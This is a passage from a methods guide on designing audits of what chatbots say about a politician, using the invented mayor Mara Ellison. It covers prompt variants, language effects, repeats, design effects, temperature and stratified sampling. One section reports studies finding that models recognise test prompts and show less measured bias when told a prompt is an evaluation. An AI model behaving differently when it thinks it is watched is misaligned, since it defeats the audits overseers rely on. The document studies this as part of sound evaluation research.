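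Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models in November 2024. One of them, Llama-3.1 70B, also coded the stance of every answer. With the neutral framing, every model had a majority stance on more than 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its answers fell into the same category. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was mostly neutral on 69 of these and leaned consistently for or against on the other 111, although the prompts did not ask it to take a side. These results describe how models from late 2024 responded to writing requests, not factual questions.

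In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study publicised by Chalmers University, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the method to newer models before Sweden's election of September 2026. They combined 107 proposals, 97 from three popular online voter guides and 10 of their own, with 77 IssueBench templates in Swedish and three framings. Each of six models received each of the 24,717 prompts once, and 146,350 of the 148,302 attempts produced text. With the neutral framing, ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

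The absence of opposition may come from the prompts. IssueBench's neutral framing is a bare noun phrase, but the Swedish neutral framing could produce "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which asks for one side. Results for two proposals about legal gender also suggest that the prompts matter. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. Models that mostly argue for whatever the prompt proposes would produce this pattern. Bruinsma and colleagues caution that the wording and selection of the proposals could explain the missing opposition. They also chose the templates by judgement, so the templates are not an estimate of what Swedish voters ask chatbots to write.

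### When a rewording changes the question

A *prompt variant* is a new wording that asks for the same thing as the original question. An auditor can test whether a wording qualifies by writing a complete and fair answer to the original and judging whether it would fully satisfy someone who typed the new wording, then doing the same in reverse. If either person would find something missing or irrelevant, the wordings ask different questions. The new wording must also not presuppose anything that the original leaves open. Two people should apply the test separately, before they see any of the model's answers, so that they can't favour wordings whose results they like.

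| Rewording of "Who is Mara Ellison?" | Variant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "whos mara ellison" | Yes | Only the spelling and punctuation differ |
| "Can you tell me who Mara Ellison is?" | Yes | Only the politeness differs |
| "Who is Mara Ellison? One sentence please." | No | A short answer has less room for the inquiry |
| "What has Mara Ellison done about housing?" | No | This asks about her policy record |
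| "Why is Mara Ellison so controversial?" | No | The user assumes that she is |
| "Was Mara Ellison cleared by the ethics inquiry?" | No | The user supplies the claim that the audit is trying to detect |

People do ask leading questions, so a wording that fails the test may still belong in the frame, but it should be a separate question with its own weight. Suppose the auditor mistook "Why is Mara Ellison so controversial?" for a variant and used it for half of the biography prompts. If 70% of the responses to it made the claim, the biography rate would rise from 20% to 45%, and the overall estimate from 22% to 37%.

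An auditor who compares answers to different wordings has to keep everything else the same. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had models rate job applications under reworded instructions. The names of Black and White applicants were on different applications, and in the raw averages the rewording seemed to reverse the difference between the two groups' ratings. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 points to −0.01.

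### Why the frame needs more than one language

A translated prompt can pass the variant test and still get a different answer. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political topics. For every combination, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They used software to place the neutral passages on a line between the model's own supporting and opposing passages. If the passages a model wrote as neutral on immigration fall near the middle in English but close to the supporting side in Thai, the prompt language has shifted the model's *neutral point*.

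Differences related to language accounted for 62% of the systematic variance in the neutral point, topic for 26%, and differences related to the model for 12%. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so an auditor can't correct an English result by adding a fixed amount for each language.

The systematic part was only 12% of the total variance. The other 88% was variation among passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, each from a different prompt. Lowering the temperature to zero barely changed this share. It reflects differences in content as well as wording, since some prompts asked for different things, such as a news article about one aspect of a topic and a report about another. Even switching between near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change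 of model. An audit that uses a single wording in a single language could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for a property of the model.

The study used one translation of each phrase, so it can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of the translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested independent translations of a political questionnaire. The broad differences between languages remained, but the wording affected the size of some shifts and occasionally their direction. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of models reversed in Spanish or French compared with English, though some of these reversals were between models that were nearly tied. The paper also cites a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few significant differences among five Western European languages.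 Language therefore doesn't always matter, but an auditor can't know whether it matters for a particular subject without testing it.

Suppose a quarter of the questions about Ellison are in Spanish, and the inquiry appears in 10% of the Spanish answers and 26% of the English ones. The overall prevalence is 22%, but an English-only audit would report 26%. Translating the English questions would fix this only if Spanish speakers asked the same things, so it is better to collect questions from Spanish speakers directly.

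### Prompts that look like tests

Even a well-chosen question can be unrepresentative if its form reveals that it is part of an audit. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real conversations. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognizing a test can also change a model's answers. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the measured bias of almost all the models shown.

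Vohra and Ravikiran examined the problem in an audit of 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. In one task, models ranked four applicants. The transparent version used four identical applications under names that suggested different races. The disguised version also varied the quality of the applications, with each level of quality appearing equally often for each race across the set. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for.

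The models identified the transparent requests as tests of fairness 100% of the time when given multiple-choice options and 89% of the time when answering in their own words. For disguised requests, the rates were 70% and 2%. But the multiple-choice rate was 74% for similar requests with no racial contrast, so the options themselves probably suggested the answer.

The models gave all four applicants the same rank in every transparent set. They also did so in every set where identical applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties could therefore reflect the identical content, so the study doesn't show that recognising the test changed the models' rankings. The transparent version also didn't show how the models would rank applicants who differ, as real applicants do. The disguised version found no reliable racial difference either, so disguising a test does not automatically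 expose a hidden bias.

Prompts that a model can recognise as a test give a portrayal audit poor coverage of what people ask. Few voters ask a chatbot to rate two mayors' integrity from 1 to 5 in a fixed format, so a sampling frame full of such prompts shows how the model answers tests. Auditors can reduce this risk by using people's own wording, asking about each mayor in a separate conversation, and leaving out rating scales and format rules that users wouldn't type. They can also send some questions in both a natural and a test-like form. If the claim rates differ, the natural form is the better guide to what users read.

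### An audit without access to logs

An outside auditor can build a reasonable frame by combining sources that have different gaps.

1. Write down whose questions the audit should describe, in which languages and during which dates. For Ellison, this might be the residents of her city, in English and Spanish, in October.
2. Ask residents what they would type into a chatbot about her, and record their exact words. Recruit them in several ways, and don't mention the inquiry.
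3. Search public logs for questions about other local politicians and substitute Ellison's name, much as IssueBench did with issues. Remove batches of automated prompts.
4. Use questions from researchers and models only to fill gaps, and label the origin of every prompt so that readers can recalculate the result without them.
5. Separate variants from new questions, and keep a count of how many people asked each question.
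6. Ask a new group of residents for questions, and count how many have no match in the frame.

The last step gives a rough measure of coverage. If 5 of 50 new questions have no match, the frame misses about 10% of what such people ask. Suppose the claim appears in 20% of answers to the questions that the frame covers. The overall prevalence is then at least 18%, if the claim never appears in answers to the missing questions, and at most 28%, if it always does. (Sampling error widens this range further.)

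Without logs, the auditor can't be certain what share of questions each kind makes up. OpenAI publishes the broad topics that people discuss in individual ChatGPT accounts, but these don't show how people divide their questions about one mayor. The auditor can calculate the result for several plausible mixes. If controversies make up 5% of the questions about Ellison, and biography and policy keep their two-to-one ratio, the prevalence is 19%. If controversies make up 30%, it is 33%.

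Such an audit can show what share of the chatbot's answers mentioned the inquiry, for the questions, languages, dates and kind of account the auditor used. The auditor can also report the range from 19% to 33%, along with the assumptions behind it. The auditor cannot claim that 22% of the people who ask about Ellison read about the inquiry, because only the company's logs could confirm the mix of questions behind that figure. Even without the logs, if the chatbot mentions the inquiry in more than 15% of its answers to each kind of question in the frame, the share across all those kinds must exceed 15%, whatever the mix.

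## Dividing the budget between more prompts and more repeats

Suppose Ellison's auditor can collect 400 answers. The auditor could ask 400 different questions once each, 40 questions ten times each, or one question 400 times. A *repeat* is another answer to the same prompt under the same settings. If the auditor draws the questions at random, in proportion to how often people ask them, the estimates from each plan average 22% over many audits, but the typical error ranges from 2 points with 400 questions to 29 points with one.

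### Why repeats cannot replace prompts

Each question has its own claim rate, p, which is the share of its answers that would mention the inquiry if the auditor could ask the question endlessly. The variance of p across questions is the *between-prompt variance*, B. Answers to the same question also vary by chance, with variance p(1 − p), and the average of this variance over all questions is the *within-prompt variance*, W.

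The observed rate for a question is its true rate plus a chance error, and averaging m repeats divides the variance of that error by m. The observed rate of one randomly drawn question therefore has variance B + W/m. Averaging over k independently drawn questions divides this by k:

variance of the estimate = B/k + W/(km)

For Ellison, B is 0.0816 and W is 0.09. They add up to 0.1716, the variance of a single yes-or-no observation with a 22% chance of yes (0.22 × 0.78). Differences between the three kinds of question account for only about 0.028 of B. The rest comes from differences among questions of the same kind, which earlier examples gave the same rate for simplicity. "Who is Mara Ellison?" probably leads the model to mention the inquiry more often than "Where did Mara Ellison grow up?"

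| Plan | B/k | W/(km) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, once each | 0.000204 | 0.000225 | 2.1 points |
| 40 prompts, ten times each | 0.002040 | 0.000225 | 4.8 points |
| One prompt, 400 times | 0.081600 | 0.000225 | 28.6 points |

W/(km) is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of answers. Spreading those answers over more prompts shrinks B/k without raising W/(km), so if new prompts are free, the best plan is to ask each one only once. Repeats can't shrink B/k. If the auditor happens to draw too many questions about controversies, repeating every question will leave their share just as high. With 40 prompts, even unlimited repeats would lower the standard error only from 4.8 points to 4.5.

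The mistake is easy to miss because repeats make an estimate look precise. An auditor who asked one question 400 times and treated the answers as independent would report a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ranking of AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The ranking's published intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and the intervals of four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models don't overlap. When Messing also included the variation between tasks and between the software harnesses that run the models, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped.

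### The design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Here each prompt is a cluster, so ρ = B/(B + W) = 0.0816/0.1716, or about 0.48. It would be 0 if every prompt had the same claim rate, and 1 if the answers to each prompt either always or never mentioned the inquiry.

The *design effect* is the variance under the actual plan divided by the variance of an equally large simple random sample. For k prompts with m repeats each, it simplifies to an expression that doesn't involve k:

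design effect = (B/k + W/(km)) / ((B + W)/(km)) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 40 prompts and ten repeats of each, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.476, or 5.3. The standard error is √5.3, or 2.3, times as large as with 400 different prompts asked once each, so the 400 answers give about as much precision as 76 answers to different prompts. If one prompt is asked 400 times, the design effect is 191 and the 400 answers give about as much precision as two.

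Survey researchers have long used this formula for interviews with several people from the same area. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well it predicts the precision of AI evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many versions of one problem. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation within a template as 0.74, using separate pilot data.

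The textbook formula predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured figure on held-out data was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template plan used a large part of the available supply, so it was more precise than the formula predicted. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction rose to 3.49.

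The same correction applies when an auditor uses a large part of a small prompt frame. If the frame holds K prompts, B/k is multiplied by 1 − k/K. Suppose Ellison's frame has only 60 equally weighted questions and the auditor asks 40 of them ten times each. The standard error is then about 3.0 points instead of 4.8. This error applies only to the prevalence across those 60 questions and would be too small for a claim about everything people might ask.

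In GSM-Symbolic, versions of one maths problem behaved so alike that an extra version added little information, and rewordings of one question about Ellison may well do the same. Four hundred prompts made from 40 questions in ten wordings each are therefore likely to give a less precise estimate than 400 different questions. An auditor who treats every wording as a separate draw from the population will understate the error.

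### When repeats pay

New prompts are rarely free. The auditor may have to recruit a resident, record the question and check whether it duplicates another. If each new prompt costs c1 and each answer costs c2 (including the cost of coding it), k prompts with m repeats cost k(c1 + m·c2). For a total budget C, the auditor can afford C/(c1 + m·c2) prompts, and substituting this for k in the variance gives:

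variance = (B + W/m)(c1 + m·c2)/C = (B·c1 + W·c2 + B·c2·m + W·c1/m)/C

In the final bracket, only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where B·c2 = W·c1/m², so:

best m = √((c1/c2) × (W/B))

The best m does not depend on the budget, so a larger budget should be spent on more prompts, not more repeats of each. For Ellison, W/B is 1.1. If a new prompt costs ten times as much as an answer, the best m is √11, or about 3. If they cost the same, it is 1.

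Suppose a new prompt costs $5, an answer costs 50 cents and the budget is $650.

| Repeats per prompt | Prompts | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 118 | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3.3 points |
| 5 | 86 | 430 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 65 | 650 | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 43 | 860 | 4.5 points |

Anything from two to five repeats per prompt gives almost the same precision, so the auditor needs only a rough idea of the costs and variances. Using far more repeats than the optimum reduces precision more. The plan with 860 answers is less precise than the one with 118, although both cost the same.

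Repeats also help when the supply of questions is fixed. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would require as many answers as asking each original question twice, but would cut the variance by half.

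For multiple-choice tests, Miller recommends reading off the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. This gives the result of endless repeats from a single run, but it only works if the answer is a single token and the model does not reason in writing beforehand. A claim about an inquiry can appear anywhere in an answer and in many wordings, so an audit of portrayal has to generate the text.

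If the estimand is a fixed list of questions, B/k drops out of the error and only more repeats can reduce what remains. Comparing models on the same questions comes close to this situation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models across many tests and found that the models in a pair tended to do well on the same questions. Much of the between-question variance therefore cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and most of what remains usually comes from chance differences between answers. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard error from chance in the answers was about twice that from the choice of questions. It was about six times as large when two versions of a model trained from the same starting point were compared on a coding test. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error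 in that case to about a quarter of its size.

An auditor who asks the same questions about Ellison and another mayor may therefore want more repeats than one who only estimates Ellison's 22%. The formula for the best m still applies, but the auditor must calculate B and W from the differences between the two mayors' answers.

### What a pilot must contain

The auditor doesn't know B and W in advance, and a pilot with one answer per prompt can't separate them. If the claim appears in about 22% of the pilot's answers, each prompt might have a 22% chance of producing it, in which case repeats would be as useful as new prompts. But it might also be that 22% of the prompts always produce the claim and the rest never do, in which case repeats would add no information.

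Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate the within-prompt variance, W, separately from the between-prompt variance, B. If a prompt produces the claim with probability p, its two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance for that prompt. The estimate of W is therefore half the share of prompts whose two answers disagree. If the auditor asks 50 questions twice each and nine pairs disagree, the estimate is (9/50)/2, or 0.09. If the claim appears in 22% of all the pilot's answers, the total variance is 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.1716, which leaves about 0.0816 for B.

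It is tempting to estimate B directly as the variance of the observed rates, but this counts some chance as a difference between prompts. With two repeats, the variance of the observed rates is B + W/2 on average, or 0.127 for Ellison, which is 55% too high. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, demonstrated the problem with models that judge which of two responses is better. In one check they sent a model identical text under different labels, as if each label were a new wording, so that the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per label, the uncorrected estimate of the wording effect was 0.041. Correcting for chance brought it to −0.005. (Corrected estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is at or near zero.)

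A pilot also needs enough prompts. In Qiu's tests on GSM-Symbolic, pilots based on six original questions mostly gave predictions between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 questions, the range narrowed to between 11% too low and 16% too high. The pilot with 15 questions took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan, so a pilot like this is worth running only if the auditor reuses its results.

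Old data can be used instead. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu found that results from three earlier AI systems predicted the precision for a typical new one with a median error of 1%. An auditor who measures Ellison's portrayal every month can likewise use each month's results to plan the next round. But the intraclass correlation varied from about 0.01 to 0.07 between systems, so data from one chatbot are only a rough guide to another.

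### Temperature as part of the design

Trying to eliminate W by lowering the temperature to zero biases the averages, as described earlier, and may only move the variance from W to B, which repeats cannot reduce.

For a yes-or-no measurement, B + W always equals θ(1 − θ), where θ is the overall prevalence. If the model gave exactly the same answer every time at temperature zero, W would be zero and B would equal θ(1 − θ). If Ellison's prevalence happened to stay at 22%, B would rise from 0.0816 to 0.1716. An audit with 400 prompts would still have a standard error of 2.1 points. An audit with 40 prompts would have a standard error of 6.5 points however many repeats it used, compared with 4.8 points for ten repeats at the ordinary temperature. In Miller's version of this calculation, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, temperature zero leaves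 the average unchanged but triples the between-question variance.

Feng and colleagues observed the same shift when they had the open model Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of responses under 48 wordings of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the variation between identical calls from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised the variation due to wording from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate of the wording effect was 0.055 at both temperatures, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed the change. The model was giving verdicts rather than describing people, but lowering the temperature makes the likeliest tokens more likely in both tasks.

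Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to server traffic. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. In an extreme example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Differences during text generation are far smaller, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. In one of the company's tests, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts, all beginning with the same 102 tokens, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

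*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the amount of variation depended on the type and number of processors as well as the batch size. Messing cites a study in which such differences alone caused a model's accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. The variation that remains at temperature zero can't replace the ordinary spread of answers, because it depends on server conditions and near-ties rather than on the probabilities that users' answers are drawn from.

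Some models don't let the auditor choose the temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a developer requests, so an audit script that sets it to zero would run at the model's own setting without the auditor noticing. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists similar restrictions for most of OpenAI's reasoning models.

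An audit of what people read about Ellison should use the temperature at which the chatbot runs for them, so temperature zero is right only if the product under study runs at zero. In a consumer app, this means leaving the settings alone. An auditor using an API should check and report the temperature actually used.

### Total evaluation error

B and W are enough when every prompt is a separate draw from the frame. Many audits have more structure. For example, an audit might put each question into the same five templates and send the resulting prompts to three models. *Generalizability theory* handles such designs in two steps. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurements. A *G-study* estimates how much variance comes from each part of the procedure. A *D-study* then uses those estimates to project how precise a different design would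 be.

Messing adapts the theory to language models and calls the result *total evaluation error*. The framework splits each score into an overall average, separate effects for the question, the wording, the temperature and the model, and *interactions*, which are effects of particular combinations of these. If a polite wording raised the claim rate for one question about Ellison and lowered it for another, that would be an interaction between question and wording. The rest of the score comes from chance differences between repeats and, to a small degree, more complicated combinations.

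The framework treats questions and wordings as samples from larger populations, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. It treats temperatures and models as deliberate choices. Repeating an audit many times on one model doesn't show how another model would have answered, so Messing recommends averaging over several such choices or reporting how much the result changes between them.

For one model at one temperature, with N questions in the same V wordings and R repeats of each, a simplified version of the projection is:

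variance = (question variance)/N + (wording variance)/V + (interaction variance)/(NV) + (repeat variance)/(NVR)

Adding questions does not reduce the wording term, because the same wordings apply to all of them. Suppose an auditor puts every question about Ellison into a single template, and the variance between equally suitable templates is only 0.001. The standard error then cannot fall below √0.001, or 3.2 points, however many questions the auditor asks. Collecting prompts in people's own words avoids this problem, because each question has its own wording.

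Messing tested the projections on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with an answer key for checking the estimates. The test compared three ways to use the same number of model calls on a pool of 200 questions.

| Plan | How it spends the calls | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | One wording, each question three times | 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the guided plan |
| No repeats | One wording, each question once | Stops falling when the questions run out |
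| Guided | A pilot of 30 questions, then more questions, then more wordings | About half that of the plan without repeats at larger budgets |

The plan with three repeats did worse because it used two thirds of its calls on repeats that added hardly any information. The guided plan did better than the plan without repeats only at budgets where all 200 questions were already in use. An auditor who can keep collecting questions about Ellison can keep reducing the error without a D-study. The D-study's projections are more useful when questions are scarce, or when the budget has to be divided among several parts of the procedure.

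In a second demonstration, on safety ratings, most of the variance came from the choice of judge models. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each roughly halved the standard error but took nine times as many judge calls. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats took 120 times as many calls as the original setup and reduced the error by only about another 5%.

### How large the components are

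Intraclass correlations vary so much between tasks that no single number of repeats suits every task. The table shows the design effect each correlation would produce with ten answers per cluster.

| Measurement | Cluster | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | 100 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | Prompt | 0.82 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Maths problems (Qiu) | Template | 0.74 | 7.7 | 13 |
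| Ellison's inquiry (invented) | Prompt | 0.48 | 5.3 | 19 |
| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | Prompt | 0.31 | 3.8 | 26 |
| Programming tasks (Qiu) | Code repository | 0.04 | 1.3 | 75 |

The figures for ideas come from the January 2026 experiment by Haase and colleagues, in which 12 models suggested uses for a plastic bottle. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Differences between models accounted for 41% and 51% respectively, interactions between model and prompt for 12% and 11%, and chance for the rest. An auditor studying a single model can leave out the differences between models and count the interactions as differences between prompts, which gives the correlations of 0.82 and 0.31. If a new prompt cost as much as ten answers, the best number of repeats would be one or two for originality and about five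 for the number of ideas, even though both are measured on the same texts.

The prompts are part of the reason. Some pushed for originality, for instance by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet, but none asked for a particular number of ideas. Four others changed only the phrasing, format, order of information or spelling, and their responses were about as original as those to the basic prompt. If all the prompts had varied only in these minor ways, their share of the variance would have been much smaller. A variance share therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as the model. Ellison's B would also fall if the frame contained only biography questions with similar claim rates.

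The subject matter also has an effect. Versions of a maths problem need the same solution, so a model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Two programming tasks from the same repository may otherwise have little in common. For a claim about a person, B is large if some questions nearly always elicit it and others almost never do, and W is large if most questions elicit it about half the time.

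Published shares of variance may also have different denominators. Haase and colleagues divided up the variance of single responses, in which no chance variation has been averaged out. Messing's shares for MMLU are of the variance of an average over 200 questions, four wordings and eight repeats, among other factors, and most of the chance variation has already averaged out. Questions made up 80% of that variance and wording less than 3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Haase and colleagues' figures for ideas.

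Some studies do not separate the effect of wording from chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) measured how much small changes to the questions altered models' test results, and Messing cites it for the finding that such changes explain nearly half of the variance in performance. *Brittlebench* treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound because its main analysis does not separate out the variation between runs.

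A single faulty wording can also dominate the result. Messing tried a fifth wording on MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the system cut off many of the responses before they reached an answer. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from under 3% to 70%. If a pilot shows a large effect of wording, the auditor should therefore read some of the answers before adding more wordings.

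## Stratifying the prompts and weighting the answers

With 400 different questions drawn at random and one answer to each, the Ellison audit has a standard error of 2.07 points. Part of that error comes from chance variation in the mix of questions. A tenth of the questions people ask about her concern controversies, so the sample should contain 40 of them, but roughly one sample in nine will contain 30 or fewer, or 50 or more. Each controversies question beyond 40 raises the estimate. An auditor who knows each stratum's share of the questions can prevent this variation by fixing the number from each stratum in advance and drawing at random within it.

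Drawing prompts at random within each stratum matters as much as fixing how many to draw. In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose a sample of census records to keep before the rest were destroyed. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages matched the national ones on a few known characteristics. Neyman (1934) showed in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that estimates from such a sample are generally biased unless the known characteristics have a straight-line relationship with the quantity being measured. When he plotted income against the birth rate, one of the characteristics Gini and Galvani had used, the relationship was far from a straight line. Random sampling within strata doesn't require this assumption. An auditor who hand-picks "typical" questions about a mayor is also choosing a sample by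 judgment, usually without matching it to the full set of questions on any known characteristic.

### The estimator and its error

The stratified estimate is the weighted average of the claim rates in the strata:

estimate = Σ W(h) × r(h)

Here W(h) is the share of all questions that belong to stratum h, and r(h) is the share of the sampled answers in that stratum that contain the claim. If the auditor samples the strata independently and uses only a small part of each, the variance is:

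variance = Σ W(h)² × p(h)(1 − p(h)) / n(h)

where p(h) is the true claim rate and n(h) the number of answers in the stratum. Only variation inside the strata appears in the formula. As Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, points out, if every item in a stratum had the same value, the estimate would have no error at all, however much the strata differed from one another.

Under *proportional allocation*, each stratum gets the same share of the sample as it has of the population, so Ellison's auditor collects 240 biography answers, 120 policy answers and 40 controversies answers. The variance simplifies to Σ W(h)p(h)(1 − p(h))/n, or 0.144/400, and the standard error is 1.90 points. Under simple random sampling, the numerator would be 0.1716. Stratification removes the difference, 0.0276, which is the variance between the three claim rates. Simple random sampling would need about 477 answers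 to be as precise.

*Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) notes that, for sampling with replacement, proportional allocation is never less precise than simple random sampling. Proportional allocation also simplifies the arithmetic, because the plain average of the 400 answers equals the weighted estimate. *Stratified Samples* (2012), a set of course notes, remarks that anybody can calculate this average without statistical training.

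### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation doesn't account for answers varying more in some strata than in others. One more answer in a stratum cuts that stratum's part of the variance by roughly W²S²/n², where S is the standard deviation inside the stratum, √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no claim. If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor could lower the total variance by moving an answer to the first from the second. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions equal, so n(h) is proportional to W(h)S(h). Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. If answers cost more in some strata, the auditor also divides W(h)S(h) by the square root of the stratum's cost per answer.

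For Ellison, the standard deviations are 0.40 for biography, 0.30 for policy and 0.46 for controversies. Multiplied by the weights, these become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.046. Splitting the 400 answers in those proportions gives about 255 for biography, 96 for policy and 49 for controversies.

| Plan | Biography | Policy | Controversies | Standard error, overall | Standard error, controversies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
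| Simple random | about 240 | about 120 | about 40 | 2.07 points | about 7 points |
| Proportional | 240 | 120 | 40 | 1.90 | 7.2 |
| Neyman | 255 | 96 | 49 | 1.88 | 6.5 |
| Extra controversies | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1.97 | 4.6 |
| Equal | 133 | 133 | 134 | 2.26 | 4.0 |

Switching from proportional to Neyman allocation improves precision only about as much as collecting eight more answers, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measurement hardly changes across most claim rates. It is 0.5 when the claim rate is 50% and still 0.3 when the rate is 10% or 90%. According to a sampling manual from the European road-safety project DaCoTA, Neyman allocation hardly improves on proportional allocation when every stratum's rate lies between 10% and 90%. In the manual's example of two equal strata, one with a rate of 50%, Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 6% if the other stratum's rate is 10%,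 and by 13% if it is 5%.

Quantities without an upper limit can differ far more in their spread between strata. Cochran estimates the total 1930 population of 64 large American cities, which was 19.6 million, from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities form one stratum, with nearly ten times the variance of the other 48. The standard error is 2.4 million for a simple random sample, 1.4 million for proportional allocation and 1.0 million for 12 cities from each stratum, which is almost exactly the Neyman allocation. An audit that counts the words about the inquiry in each answer, instead of recording whether the answer mentions it, could have similarly large differences in variance between its strata.

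For a yes-or-no claim, the gain is large when the claim is rare everywhere except in one small stratum. Suppose another claim about Ellison appeared in 1% of biography and policy answers but in half of the controversies answers. Neyman allocation would put 143 of the 400 answers into controversies and reduce the standard error from 0.92 points to 0.70. Proportional allocation would need about 700 answers to match that.

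But the auditor has to guess the rates beforehand, and a bad guess can make the estimates less precise. If the auditor planned for that rarer claim and then used the same sample to measure the ethics inquiry, the standard error for the inquiry would be 2.11 points, slightly larger than with no stratification. Most audits count many claims in the same answers, and the best allocation for one will rarely suit them all. Neyman considered this problem too. In a survey of Polish workers, everything of interest was closely related to the number of workers in each district, so a preliminary enquiry could guide the allocation. Where researchers cannot tell in advance which characteristics they will study, he recommended sampling in proportion to the size of the strata.

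### A separate estimate for controversies

Stratifying can improve precision for the whole population, but Cochran also recommends it when the researcher wants an estimate of known precision for one part of that population. Readers of an audit of Ellison will probably want to know what the chatbot tells people who ask about controversies. With 40 such answers, a 95% interval around an estimate of 70% runs from about 56% to 84%, and with 100 it narrows to about 61% to 79%.

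Taking the extra 60 answers from the other two strata raises the overall standard error only slightly, from 1.90 to 1.97 points. Taking equal numbers from every stratum raises it to 2.26, because biography questions carry 60% of the weight but then supply only a third of the answers. Each additional stratum also takes work to set up and leaves fewer answers in the others. DaCoTA's manual finds little gain in precision beyond six to ten strata, and the auditor needs at least two answers per stratum to estimate its variance.

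Oversampling a stratum makes the weights essential. In the plan with extra controversies, the claim would appear on average in 40 of the 200 biography answers, 10 of the 100 policy answers and 70 of the 100 controversies answers. The total is 120 of 400, so an auditor who forgot the weights would report 30% instead of 22%. The usual 95% interval around 30% would run from 25.5% to 34.5% and exclude the true value. Even the mild oversampling under Neyman allocation would produce an unweighted average of 23.7%.

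### Weighting by the chance of selection

Stratum weights are a special case of a more general method. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to handle samples in which units have unequal chances of selection. If π is the probability that the sampling procedure selects a given question, its answer gets a *design weight* of 1/π, because it stands for that many questions in the frame. The estimated prevalence is:

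estimate = (1/N) × Σ y/π

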